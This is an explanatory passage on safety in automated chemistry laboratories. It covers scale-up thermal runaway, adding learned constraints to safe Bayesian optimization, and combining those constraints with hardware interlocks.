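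Using small quantities limits the harm a reaction can do, and scaling up removes that protection. Yang, Deng and Yang describe a graduate student who had heated a new energy-storage material several times in small amounts at a university. In 2016 the student and two company workers heated 50 kg of the same mixture in a workshop, and it exploded, killing all three.

In the thermal-runaway example, this can happen without any change to the recipe. When every dimension of a vessel doubles, its volume and heat output grow eightfold but its surface grows only fourfold, so each unit of surface has to carry away twice as much heat. In the earlier heat-balance equation, the factor of 3.03 K becomes 6.06 K, which has the same effect as making the block 10 degrees hotter. The runaway threshold falls from just above 68 °C to just above 58 °C, so the chemist's trusted recipe at 60 °C would run away in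 the larger vessel. An optimizer's best recipe therefore needs a new safety assessment before anyone makes a larger batch.

### What it takes to add a constraint

Ceilings can be very restrictive. A laboratory that allows only three wells because of a possible cyanide release leaves most of its plate unused, although the true release may be a hundred times smaller than the one assumed. Measuring the gas and adding a constraint could recover that capacity, but this also has drawbacks.

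A slow instrument may be enough for a learned constraint, which needs a reading before the software chooses the next run. Protecting the current vial requires a faster response. Suppose a vial can withstand 6 bar, its pressure is rising by 1 bar every 10 seconds, and switching off the heater takes 20 seconds to have any effect. The system has to switch off the heater by the time the pressure reaches 4 bar, assuming the reaction stops when the heating does.

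The measurement also has to be attributable to a particular recipe. A single cyanide sensor in the enclosure measures the total from all 96 wells, so if each well holds a different recipe, the software cannot identify which one produced the gas. The software could fill each plate with a single recipe, but each plate would then provide one hazard measurement instead of 96.

The limit depends on who might breathe the air. For cyanide, 4.7 ppm is a sensible limit where people work. The air inside a locked enclosure could exceed it if the fan clears the gas before the door opens.

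The new function also needs its own norm limit, as *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) points out. A chemist who had no good way to choose this limit for the temperature margin must now choose one for pressure too.

The starting conditions must also satisfy the new constraint, and earlier runs without a gauge do not show that they do. A worst-case calculation can help establish this. Suppose the cap on the 10 ml vial, which has 7 ml of headspace, can withstand 3 bar above the outside pressure. At 60 °C, warmed air and steam account for about 0.3 bar of that, and each millimole of reaction gas adds 4.0 bar. A recipe that can make no more than 0.67 mmol of gas at that temperature is safe to start with if there is no other source of gas. The search can then use the gauge to find out whether larger amounts are safe.

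### Why the search gets smaller

Because the algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues applies every constraint to every condition, an extra constraint can shrink the certified region but never enlarge it. In the earlier example, the temperature margin certified everything from 44 °C to 76 °C. Suppose readings from the new gauge establish a pressure margin of at least 1.2 bar at 60 °C, and the margin can shrink by at most 0.2 bar per degree. The certified region then extends 6 degrees either way, from 54 °C to 66 °C, which leaves the robot 12 of the original 32 degrees. It no longer tries 76 °C, where the vial burst.

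The confidence intervals can also widen, because a new function can raise both *B* and γ in the formula for β. If the functions have unrelated kernels, the squares of their norms add. Suppose the yield and the temperature margin each have a norm of 2, so *B* = √(4 + 4) ≈ 2.8. With δ = 0.05, σ = 0.25 and γ = 6, β is about 6.0. Adding a pressure function with the same norm raises *B* to √12 ≈ 3.5. If it also raises γ to 9, β becomes about 7.1.

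The temperature prediction at 60 °C was 11 K with a standard deviation of 1 K. Its lower confidence bound falls from 5.0 K to 3.9 K, so the temperature constraint alone now certifies conditions up to 68 °C instead of 70 °C. The laboratory has learned nothing new about temperature, and some of the caution comes only from covering another function with the same overall guarantee.

Laboratories that fix β at 2 avoid this widening, but each new constraint adds another chance of error. If the model is accurate, a condition whose lower bound for one constraint sits at the limit has about a 2.3% chance of breaking that limit. If its lower bounds for two constraints both sit at their limits, the chance of breaking at least one can be as high as 4.6%.

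*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* warns that the extra caution can also leave the search stuck in a poor starting set. A new constraint is therefore most worthwhile when the hazard varies a lot between recipes and the laboratory can measure it well. If vials burst only rarely, a shield and a relief cap may protect people better and restrict the search less.

### Interlocks and learned constraints

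A learned constraint affects which experiment the software requests. A hard interlock, such as a switch that cuts the heater at 80 °C, acts on the equipment while the experiment runs. When the thermostat failed at Santa Barbara, the heaters would have stayed on even if an optimizer had requested a safe temperature. A separate probe and cut-out could have switched them off before the disc broke.

An interlock needs a working sensor and a sensible threshold, but not a Gaussian process, a norm or a set of starting conditions. It does not help the optimizer find better recipes. If the software does not account for the 80 °C switch, it may keep requesting conditions that trip it. A learned constraint with a limit below 80 °C would steer the search away from those conditions, leaving the switch to handle failures. The software should also record a tripped run as a violation rather than discard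 it as a missing measurement.

*Safe-SDL* puts its last layer of protection on dedicated hardware with verified firmware, which can reject commands from the planning software. During an experiment, *PUDA* (2026), a control system for self-driving laboratories, lets AI agents choose named commands and their settings but not rewrite the code that drives the equipment. Its validator checks that a command exists and has the right structure. Device-specific limits, such as a maximum temperature, must still come from the driver, an interlock, laboratory procedure or a person.

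A learned constraint and an interlock give much better combined protection if their failures are independent. Suppose the constraint fails in 5% of campaigns and the interlock fails 1% of the times it is needed. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in about one campaign in 2,000. If both rely on the same temperature probe and it reads 20 degrees too low, they may fail together, which is a good reason to pay for a second probe.

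A temperature cut-out will not trip when a cold vial releases cyanide, but an interlock can check that a protection is working instead of measuring the hazard. An airflow switch in the exhaust duct can stop the robot from opening vials when the fan fails, and a timer can keep the door locked until the fan has cleared the enclosure. Both work for any gas the fan can remove, including one nobody anticipated.
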